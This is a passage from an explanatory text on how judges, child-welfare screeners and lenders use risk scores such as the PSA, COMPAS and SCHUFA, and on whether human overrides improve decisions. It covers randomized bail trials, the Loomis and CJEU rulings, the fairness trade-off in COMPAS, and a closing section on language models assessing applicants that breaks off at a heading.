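Whether ignoring a score makes judges' decisions worse depends on what they rely on instead. Some evidence points to habit. In a 2001 study discussed in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Dhami and Ayton reproduced British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts about each case, which suggests that judges don't weigh every detail. But a simple rule can be a good one. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a rule based only on age and earlier missed court dates predicted failure to appear about as well as machine learning with 64 facts.

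The differences between judges are more damaging. If one Kentucky judge releases 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail and another almost none, they are unlikely to both be responding to real signs of danger, even allowing for differences between their counties. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) conclude in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that courts could release more people without affecting public safety if the judges who depart most from the recommendations followed them more often.

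Leniency toward young offenders is different, because it rests on a view about punishment that a prediction can't refute. This justification is weaker for bail, where judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be lenient with young defendants there too.

Kentucky judges may have drifted back out of habit, or they may have grown more cautious after people they released missed court. Better records of their reasons would help distinguish these explanations. The loan officers in Zhejiang had to give written reasons, which researchers could compare with how the loans turned out. When a Kentucky judge told the pretrial officer "flight risk," researchers could check that only by seeing whether the defendant came back to court, which was impossible if he was in jail.

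## The Public Safety Assessment: do judges improve on the score?

Researchers could not tell from Kentucky's records whether judges had good reasons to reject so many recommendations. Two randomized trials and a study of 62 judges in one city provide better evidence on this question. The trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding bail.

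### From nine facts to a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, created the PSA in 2013, and a project called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) now supports it. According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, the foundation gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but only about half were usable. In the others, the records were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail. The formula therefore has the selective labels problem too, because it was built from cases of people whom judges had been willing to release.

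The formula uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, any earlier convictions for a misdemeanour, a felony or a violent crime, any court dates missed in the past two years, any missed before that, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. It leaves out race, ethnicity and geography, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains. The formula assigns points to each fact according to how strongly it predicts a particular outcome, and the points produce three results.

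| Outcome | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | The defendant misses a hearing and the court issues a warrant or similar order | 1 to 6 |
| New arrest | An arrest while on pretrial release | 1 to 6 |
| New violent arrest | An arrest for a violent offence while on pretrial release | flag or no flag |

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid courts to combine the three results into one number or to calculate them by hand.

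Each jurisdiction turns these results into a recommendation using its own table, which matches the two six-point scores to a level of release. For a defendant who scores 4 for missing court and 3 for new arrest, the recommendation might be release with text reminders in one county and cash bail in the next.

### What the accuracy figures mean in practice

The review of six pretrial tools cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi included the PSA and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would be rearrested if released, and a court jails the 200 with the worst scores. With an AUC of 0.70, and scores that follow a bell curve both among those who would be rearrested and among those who would not, the court would jail about 78 people who would be rearrested and 122 who would not. It would release the other 122 who would be rearrested. Jailing 200 defendants at random would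 include only about 40 who would be rearrested, so using the score nearly doubles that number, but most of the people with the worst scores would still not have been rearrested.

In a simulation, a machine-learning model made better bail decisions than judges, though it was far more elaborate than the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the 2018 study, in which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, if courts followed its recommendations. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so they often released dangerous people arrested for minor offenses.

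### One judge in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the bail hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also received the PSA results and the recommendation from the county's table. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part and saw the score in even-numbered cases.

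| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The score changed few decisions. Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations about 75% of the time, up from about 70%, and when they differed, the recommendation was usually harsher.

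The researchers had to get around the selective labels problem to find out whether the decisions got better. Random assignment helps because both halves should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble and 150 who don't. With the score, the judge gives them to 580 who do and 130 who don't. The judge therefore makes 20 fewer mistakes of leniency. But 20 more people who would have stayed out of trouble must have received cash bail, however many such people there are in total, so the overall number of errors is the same.

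In the real data, seeing the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. This was true for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests.

No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could put bounds on how well that would have worked. In the half of cases where the judge didn't see the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so we know how they behaved. The judge set cash bail for another 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and we don't know how they would have behaved on one. Suppose 145 of the 195 stayed out of trouble. Following the tool would have meant 145 needless cash bail decisions that the judge avoided. Even if all 89 of the others would have stayed out of trouble too, the tool would have avoided only 89 needless decisions that the judge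 made, so it would have produced at least 56 more false positives than the judge.

The researchers' own calculation, which also uses the cases where the judge saw the score, gave the same result. Relying on the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail and generally would not have significantly reduced mistakes of leniency.

The tool did worst on violent arrests, but partly because of how the method counts errors. Only 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so nearly every cash bail decision counts as an error on that outcome, including those meant for people likely to miss court. The stricter decision-maker is therefore almost certain to score worse.

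Whether judges improve on the score also depends on how bad each error is. For violent arrests, the judge was clearly preferable to the score alone only if a needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who was then arrested for violence. If the wrongful release is more than about three times as bad as the needless bail, the trial is inconclusive. For missed court dates, the needless bail had to be at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date. The score alone did not come out ahead at any ratio the researchers tried.

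They used the same method to test Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They gave it the PSA's inputs, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked for a decision with reasons. It too would have set needless cash bail more often than the judge, and it made more errors overall. Newer systems might do better, since Llama 3 is an old model and had no information from the hearing or figures on how often local defendants get into trouble.

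The data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Raji and Liu also doubt that showing judges the score in alternate cases reveals how it would affect decisions if they always saw it. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike may ignore a score that is missing half the time, but might rely on it more if it came with every case. The trial would then understate the PSA's influence, though more influence would not necessarily mean better decisions.

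### Paper files in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision without a hearing. They log in to a system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record they choose to look up. For a randomly chosen half of the defendants, they also had the PSA results and recommendation.

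These judges set cash bail far more often than the PSA recommended. It recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases, but judges who didn't see its recommendation released only 18.3% of defendants that way, and judges who did see it released 23.6%. So the PSA made the judges somewhat more lenient, but they still set cash bail against its advice in 46.1% of all cases.

Whether this was an improvement depends on value judgments that a trial can't settle. In general, the more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed cash bail itself to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it.

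Their main objection applies to every risk score. A score estimates what defendants will do if released without bail, but not how bail would change their behavior. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, all with the same score, and 30 in each group would be arrested again if released without bail. In the first group, cash bail would prevent 20 of those arrests. In the second, it would prevent only 5, and 10 people who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble would lose their jobs while in jail and later commit crimes. Bail would then reduce crime in the first group and increase it in the second, even though the scores are identical.

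Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate what happens under each possible decision. They have worked out how to evaluate decisions this way but have not built such a score for courts. Nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail, so their method assumes that the researchers have all the information that influenced the judge. This assumption is easier to believe in Utah than in a courtroom, because the researchers obtained the same files the judges read. A judge might still know something that isn't in the file, such as which officers tend to exaggerate.

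### Sixty-two judges in one city

The most damaging evidence about judges comes from a different tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had built its own tool, which, like the PSA, scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new arrest.

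Judges there usually decided before the hearing, using a report that listed the scores and some facts that weren't in the formula, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To test only her judgment of risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released instead.

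Some of those people had in fact stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. This was possible because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 85% and 13.2% of those released get into trouble. Another releases 95%, and 13.6% of those released get into trouble. A line through those two points reaches 13.8% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for everyone below that score. The researchers drew a line like this through the results of all 62 judges for each of a range of scores.

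In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the rate of trouble among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen whom to release. About 69% of judges seem to have done worse than they would have by choosing at random, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. In the whole sample, 15.9% of released defendants got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

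The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the judges weren't simply focusing on the more serious outcome. But the findings depend on extending the lines to people whom judges detained. Without that or any other assumption about how those people would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that. The share was still at least 87%.

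### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. They did not differ noticeably in experience, politics, sex or race. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck doesn't explain the difference in performance.

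The better judges seem to have made good use of facts outside the formula. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from only the facts the formula used. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them. The other judges did worse than their imitation, which means their departures from their usual pattern were mostly harmful. Grove and Meehl had suspected that much expert disagreement with rules was inconsistency of this kind.

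The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and gave too little weight to warnings that a defendant might harm someone. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after weaker judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points in the following work periods. The better judges' rate did not fall this way.

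In a survey, weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race, while better judges said they considered mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. In practice, weaker judges set money bail more often, and better judges more often required treatment or counselling.

A court could try to teach these habits, but it would be difficult to give discretion only to the judges who use it well. Only about six of the 62 judges (10 per cent) do, and the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them.

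### Before an election

Kentucky's experience suggested that judges use recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. If so, recommendations should influence judges more when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards.

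Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so the extra detention did little to improve safety. The timing fits the theory about blame. But a judge worried about voters might have detained more high-risk people without any recommendation, so this doesn't show that the tool caused the increase in detention.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin trial compared one judge's decisions with and without the score. In the mid-Atlantic city every judge saw the score, so that study can't show whether seeing it helped, but it does show that most judges would have done better to follow it more closely. Both findings can be right if judges pay little attention to a score that ranks defendants better than they do.

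It is harder to explain why the score alone did worse than the judge in Wisconsin but better than most judges in the city. One reason is the cut-off. In the Wisconsin cases decided without the score, the county's table recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, and the judge set it for 25.2%. The invented figures below show how much the cut-off can matter for 100 defendants, of whom 20 would be arrested again if released.

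| | Given cash bail | Harmless people given cash bail | Future arrests missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Score with the county's cut-off | 36 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Score with a cut-off that matches the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The score ranks people in the same order with either cut-off, but it makes more errors than the judge with the county's cut-off and fewer with one that matches her release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Dane County's actual recommendations, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. The Dane County result is therefore better evidence against the county's table than against the PSA's ranking of defendants. Utah used the same PSA formula with its own table, and its recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions.

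The judges differed as well. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, the only judge in the Wisconsin trial may have been such a judge. That judge also saw defendants at a hearing, while the judges in the city had usually decided beforehand. A trial with many judges who all held proper hearings would help separate these explanations.

### When the score itself is wrong

Overrides could also be useful when a score is wrong because of bad data, like the clerical error that might have lost Dana her loan. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether people notice such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, describes how staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If it rated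 the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. As a result, some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low, though usually not by much. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

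The staff paid attention to the program. After it arrived, the share of reports investigated rose from 65% to 77% where the correct score called for a supervisor's approval, and fell from 61% to 49% elsewhere. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher than for a similar report with the same correct score and no error. When it was too high, the odds were about 19% higher, so the inflated scores may have influenced the staff a little.

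The 70% seems too large to be explained by workers simply seeing through the mistake, since they would then have treated the two reports alike. The error wasn't random, and the families whose scores came out too low may have been at greater risk in ways the program couldn't measure. When staff investigated these reports, they were also more likely to offer the family services or reopen an old case. This suggests that the workers chose well, but it doesn't show that they had noticed an error in the score.

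The call screeners were also well placed to notice a wrong score. They had heard the call and could open the records used to calculate the score, so a very low score would look wrong for a family with four earlier referrals. Bail judges usually know less about defendants. APPR requires courts to print the nine facts on every PSA report, which gives a defendant or a lawyer some chance to point out that a conviction belongs to somebody else. But in Utah, judges decide from the file alone, without the defendant or a lawyer there to point out such a mistake.

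## Loomis and SCHUFA: challenging a score in court

Defendants who get a Public Safety Assessment score can at least read the nine facts behind it. The developer of COMPAS, the commercial tool that New York's parole board adopted, keeps its formula secret. In 2016 a Wisconsin man argued that this secrecy made his sentence unlawful. In 2023 the European Union's highest court ruled on a German credit score whose formula was also secret. In both cases, someone with a bad score wanted to know how a company had calculated it.

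### Eric Loomis's sentence

In early 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. They said he had driven the car during the shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

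Before sentencing, a corrections officer wrote a report on Loomis and attached his COMPAS results. COMPAS, then made by the company Northpointe, uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate several risks from 1 to 10. It rated Loomis high risk for pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and gave him six years in prison and five under supervision.

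Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis argued first that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and couldn't check his score without knowing how COMPAS weighed the facts. The court replied that he could check the facts themselves. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. He and the judge had seen the same report, and he was free to argue that the score was wrong.

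This would catch a clerical error like the one that might have kept Dana from getting her loan, but not a fault in the formula. If COMPAS counted Loomis's arrests once as criminal history and again as a sign of bad company, he could confirm that the figure of 12 was right without ever discovering the double counting. Burgess's parole table had a similar flaw, but anyone who read it could see the problem.

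Loomis also argued that COMPAS described groups, while he was entitled to an individual sentence. The court agreed that the scores described groups. Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence even if they had never been violent. But the court thought a sentence was individual enough if the judge weighed the score with other facts and was free to disagree with it. The department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

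Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. He believed being male counted against him, while the state said COMPAS only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

The court did restrict how judges could use the score. They may use it to keep low-risk offenders out of prison or to set probation conditions, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence.

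Loomis's sentence seems not to have met this standard, since the judge had named the scores among his reasons for ruling out probation. The court relied on the judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. A judge can nearly always say that afterwards, and a defendant cannot disprove it.

### What a judge can do with a warning

The court also ordered that every sentencing report with a COMPAS score carry five written warnings:

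- The developer has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs the facts.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developer designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

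Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, although she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get". She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

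A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings encourage scepticism without telling judges how much to discount a score. The warnings don't name the critical studies or indicate how serious the criticisms are. A number can also influence people who know it is unreliable, an effect called anchoring. A judge who was thinking of three years might see a score of 9 out of 10 and settle on four without noticing why. The comment recommends excluding secret tools, or limiting their use until more research is available.

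The comment offers no direct evidence about how judges respond to these warnings. It may also overestimate how much judges defer, since Kentucky's judges rejected most of the recommendations they received.

Wisconsin might have lost little accuracy if it had insisted on a published formula. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. Lay people had also matched COMPAS in the experiment that Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated.

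### Was COMPAS biased?

The warning about minority offenders drew on an investigation the news organisation ProPublica had published less than two months before the ruling. Its journalists obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

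| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row. According to *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020), the company said that a high score meant a similar chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and that ProPublica had ignored the different rates of reoffending. ProPublica replied that things look very different to people COMPAS wrongly classes as future criminals.

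Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of fairness generally can't hold together. For any group of people,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
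- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool nevertheless rates high risk.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of reoffending of 0.5 and 0.3. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend (PPV = 0.6), and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4).

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
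| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The formula gives the same answers, 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40 for the first group and 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.17 for the second. A high rating means a 60% risk in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But a person who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get that rating in the first group as in the second, which was ProPublica's complaint.

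Equalising the false positive rates creates another inequality. The tool could raise the second group's rate to 40% by rating 280 of the 700 people who would not reoffend as high risk. But then only 180 of the 460 people rated high risk in that group would reoffend, so a high rating would mean a 39% risk there and a 60% risk in the first group. The tool could instead cut the first group's false positive rate to 17% while a high rating still meant a 60% risk, but it would then miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

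Which inequality matters more depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If a court detains them, black defendants who would not have reoffended are detained more often than their white counterparts. If they get extra help, as they can on probation, those same black defendants get it more often, and white defendants who reoffend despite low scores miss out. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

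Humerick favours equal error rates and proposes taking race into account to achieve them, on the model of affirmative action in university admissions. The US Supreme Court largely ended affirmative action in admissions in 2023, so the analogy now gives the proposal much less legal support.

The base rates are also in doubt, because an error in how ProPublica built its dataset made reoffending look more common than it was. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the overall two-year rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also lowers the share of high-rated people who reoffended, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

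A harder problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that arrest records reflect racial bias in law enforcement, and that models like COMPAS make the bias worse. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, 60 arrests there may represent fewer offenders than 60 arrests elsewhere. The same score could then mean the same risk of arrest for people in both places but a different risk of crime. The article concludes that making the scores fairer need not make them worse at predicting what courts care about. That may be right, but it depends on how far arrests misrepresent offending, and the article notes that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes.

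None of this would have been much use to a Wisconsin judge looking at a black defendant with a score of 8. If Northpointe was right, an 8 meant about the same risk of arrest as it would for a white defendant, so the judge had no reason to discount it. ProPublica's finding was also true, but the judge couldn't use it to work out whether this defendant was one of the false positives.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

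SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells scores to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

This mattered because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. Companies may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

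In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be unable to challenge either company, because the lender could say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused anybody. If a lender turns down nearly everyone below a certain score, SCHUFA has in practice made the decision before the lender's staff read the application.

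Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) conclude more broadly in *Crediting Humans* that a lender's decision is still automated if an employee approves whatever the system recommends. But the ruling gives no figure for how much weight a lender must put on a score before it "draws strongly" on it, so a lender that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to show that its staff also consider other factors.

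A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what companies must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company must "describe the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may. Dana could then learn that she would have got the loan if she had been using less than 30% of her card limits, which an American refusal notice does not have to tell her.

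The Court also ruled that a company that objects to disclosure on trade secret grounds must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In Loomis's case, neither Loomis nor the judges saw the formula.

Lenders do have one good reason for secrecy, which is that applicants may change their behaviour just to get a better score. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025) cites a study in which customers without a financial app on their phones were about 25% more likely to default. An applicant who learned this could easily install one without becoming any more likely to repay. Fair Isaac had the same worry about its scorecards.

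### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested this with 8,860 adults in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). Participants imagined being five different credit card applicants and accepted or challenged an algorithm's decision on each, earning money for correct answers. Everyone saw the applicants' full details, but the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of explanation.

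The first kind listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them. The second listed only the facts it had used and how important each was. The third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives an example of such a rule: accept anyone with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the past two years (that is, none of either).

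| Share who judged correctly | All available data | Facts used | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five applications | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored a relevant fact | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| *Confident they could challenge a wrong decision* | *72%* | *78%* | *76%* | *76%* |

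Nearly everyone noticed when the algorithm had the wrong data, such as a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. People were much worse at spotting bad reasoning, and seeing details of how the algorithm worked made them even worse at it but more confident. In one case, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000. Of those who saw the rule, 31% challenged the refusal, compared with 51% of those who saw just the list of data. Belton and colleagues suggest that people either got lost in the extra information or checked whether the lender had followed the rule instead of asking whether the rule made sense.

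The result for bad reasoning is less clear than it looks from the percentages. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if their own model predicted that the applicant would pay on time. A participant who refused a rich applicant because of a recent debt collection was marked wrong, although many lenders might agree with the refusal. Every group in the experiment also received some explanation, so it can't show whether giving an explanation is better than giving none.

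Still, it suggests that Loomis might not have gained much from reading the COMPAS formula on his own. An expert working for him could have tested the formula on other defendants, which the participants had no chance to do. Explanations to individuals seem most useful for catching wrong data, while finding faults in a formula takes someone who can examine many cases.

### Human review in German banks

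Züger and colleagues studied the other remedy, human review. They held a discussion with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders, on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The lenders' software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score, usually from SCHUFA, and shows a green, yellow or red light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

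Staff can also bypass the system when a case doesn't fit. One adviser described a couple where the man had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the software counted him as having no income. In another case, an employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Online applicants may not get this help, because the forms often have no space for an unusual situation and no adviser is there to notice it.

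Discretion could also hurt applicants. An adviser recalled colleagues refusing a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same line of business. Pay and fear of blame affected decisions too, as they did for loan officers in Zhejiang and judges in Kentucky. An employee who expects trouble over a bad loan is less likely to overrule a red light. Some staff also overestimated the software, calling it AI, while managers explained that it followed fairly simple rules.

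According to the interviewees, who work in or around lending, review can be more than a formality. The interviews don't show how often it changes a decision or whether the changes are right. The traffic light also fails to trigger an independent review for many of the people who need one. Doubtful cases go to an analyst automatically, but the man with the severance payment could get a clear red, and then his loan would depend on an adviser noticing the problem.

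### What EU law adds

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 2026, lets borrowers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. They can also ask for an explanation and a review of the decision.

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as "high-risk". Developers of such systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Lenders must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and assign trained people to oversee it. These rules might help with faults that no single applicant could find.

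Those duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028.

The Act may not cover some of the software Züger and colleagues describe, because its introductory text excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR has no such exception, so a bank customer with a red light can rely on the SCHUFA ruling whether or not the software counts as AI.

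## Language models judging how far to trust a person

The formulas behind COMPAS and the SCHUFA score are secret, but someone with access to them could work out how much each fact counts. A language model, an AI system trained on a vast amount of text, has no such formula. An institution gives it a description of a person and an instruction, such as to decide whether she should get a loan, and it writes an answer, usually with reasons. A large model contains billions of numerical weights, but none stands for missed payments or years in a job, so even its developer couldn't tell Dana how much her missed payment had counted against her.

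The points on a scorecard come from data on who repaid. A language model's training text includes a great deal that people have written about borrowers, babysitters and criminals, but usually nobody has trained the model to predict the outcome in question. If it puts Dana's risk of default at 10%, the figure may not be based on any record of defaults, though it could still be a good estimate. A lender can check by running the model on old applications and counting how many of the people it rated at 10% defaulted, but the lender will know the outcome only for applicants it approved.

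### What a model can read

A language model can read much of the soft information that scorecards left out. It could read a letter from Dana explaining that she missed the payment in the month she changed banks, or a loan officer's ten years of notes on a shopkeeper. Lenders no longer need to leave such remarks out to save computer memory.

Such remarks also call for caution because they can be gossip or prejudice. A letter does too, because it comes from the applicant, unlike a payment record, which comes from her creditors. Once applicants learn that a good explanation helps, many more will offer one, and they can have another language model write it.

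It may be safer to have the language model read and a formula decide. The crude formula in Meehl's book worked this way, using skilled readers' ratings. A lender could have the model sort applicants' letters by topic, as Chen and colleagues did with loan officers' comments, and use a formula that gives points only for topics that had predicted repayment.

The reasons a language model gives can't replace checking its decisions against actual repayments. The model generates them as it generates any other text, and they may omit something that affected the decision. Changing one detail in the description and running the model again is more informative, because it shows whether that detail changes the answer.

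### Lerman and Dover's experiment

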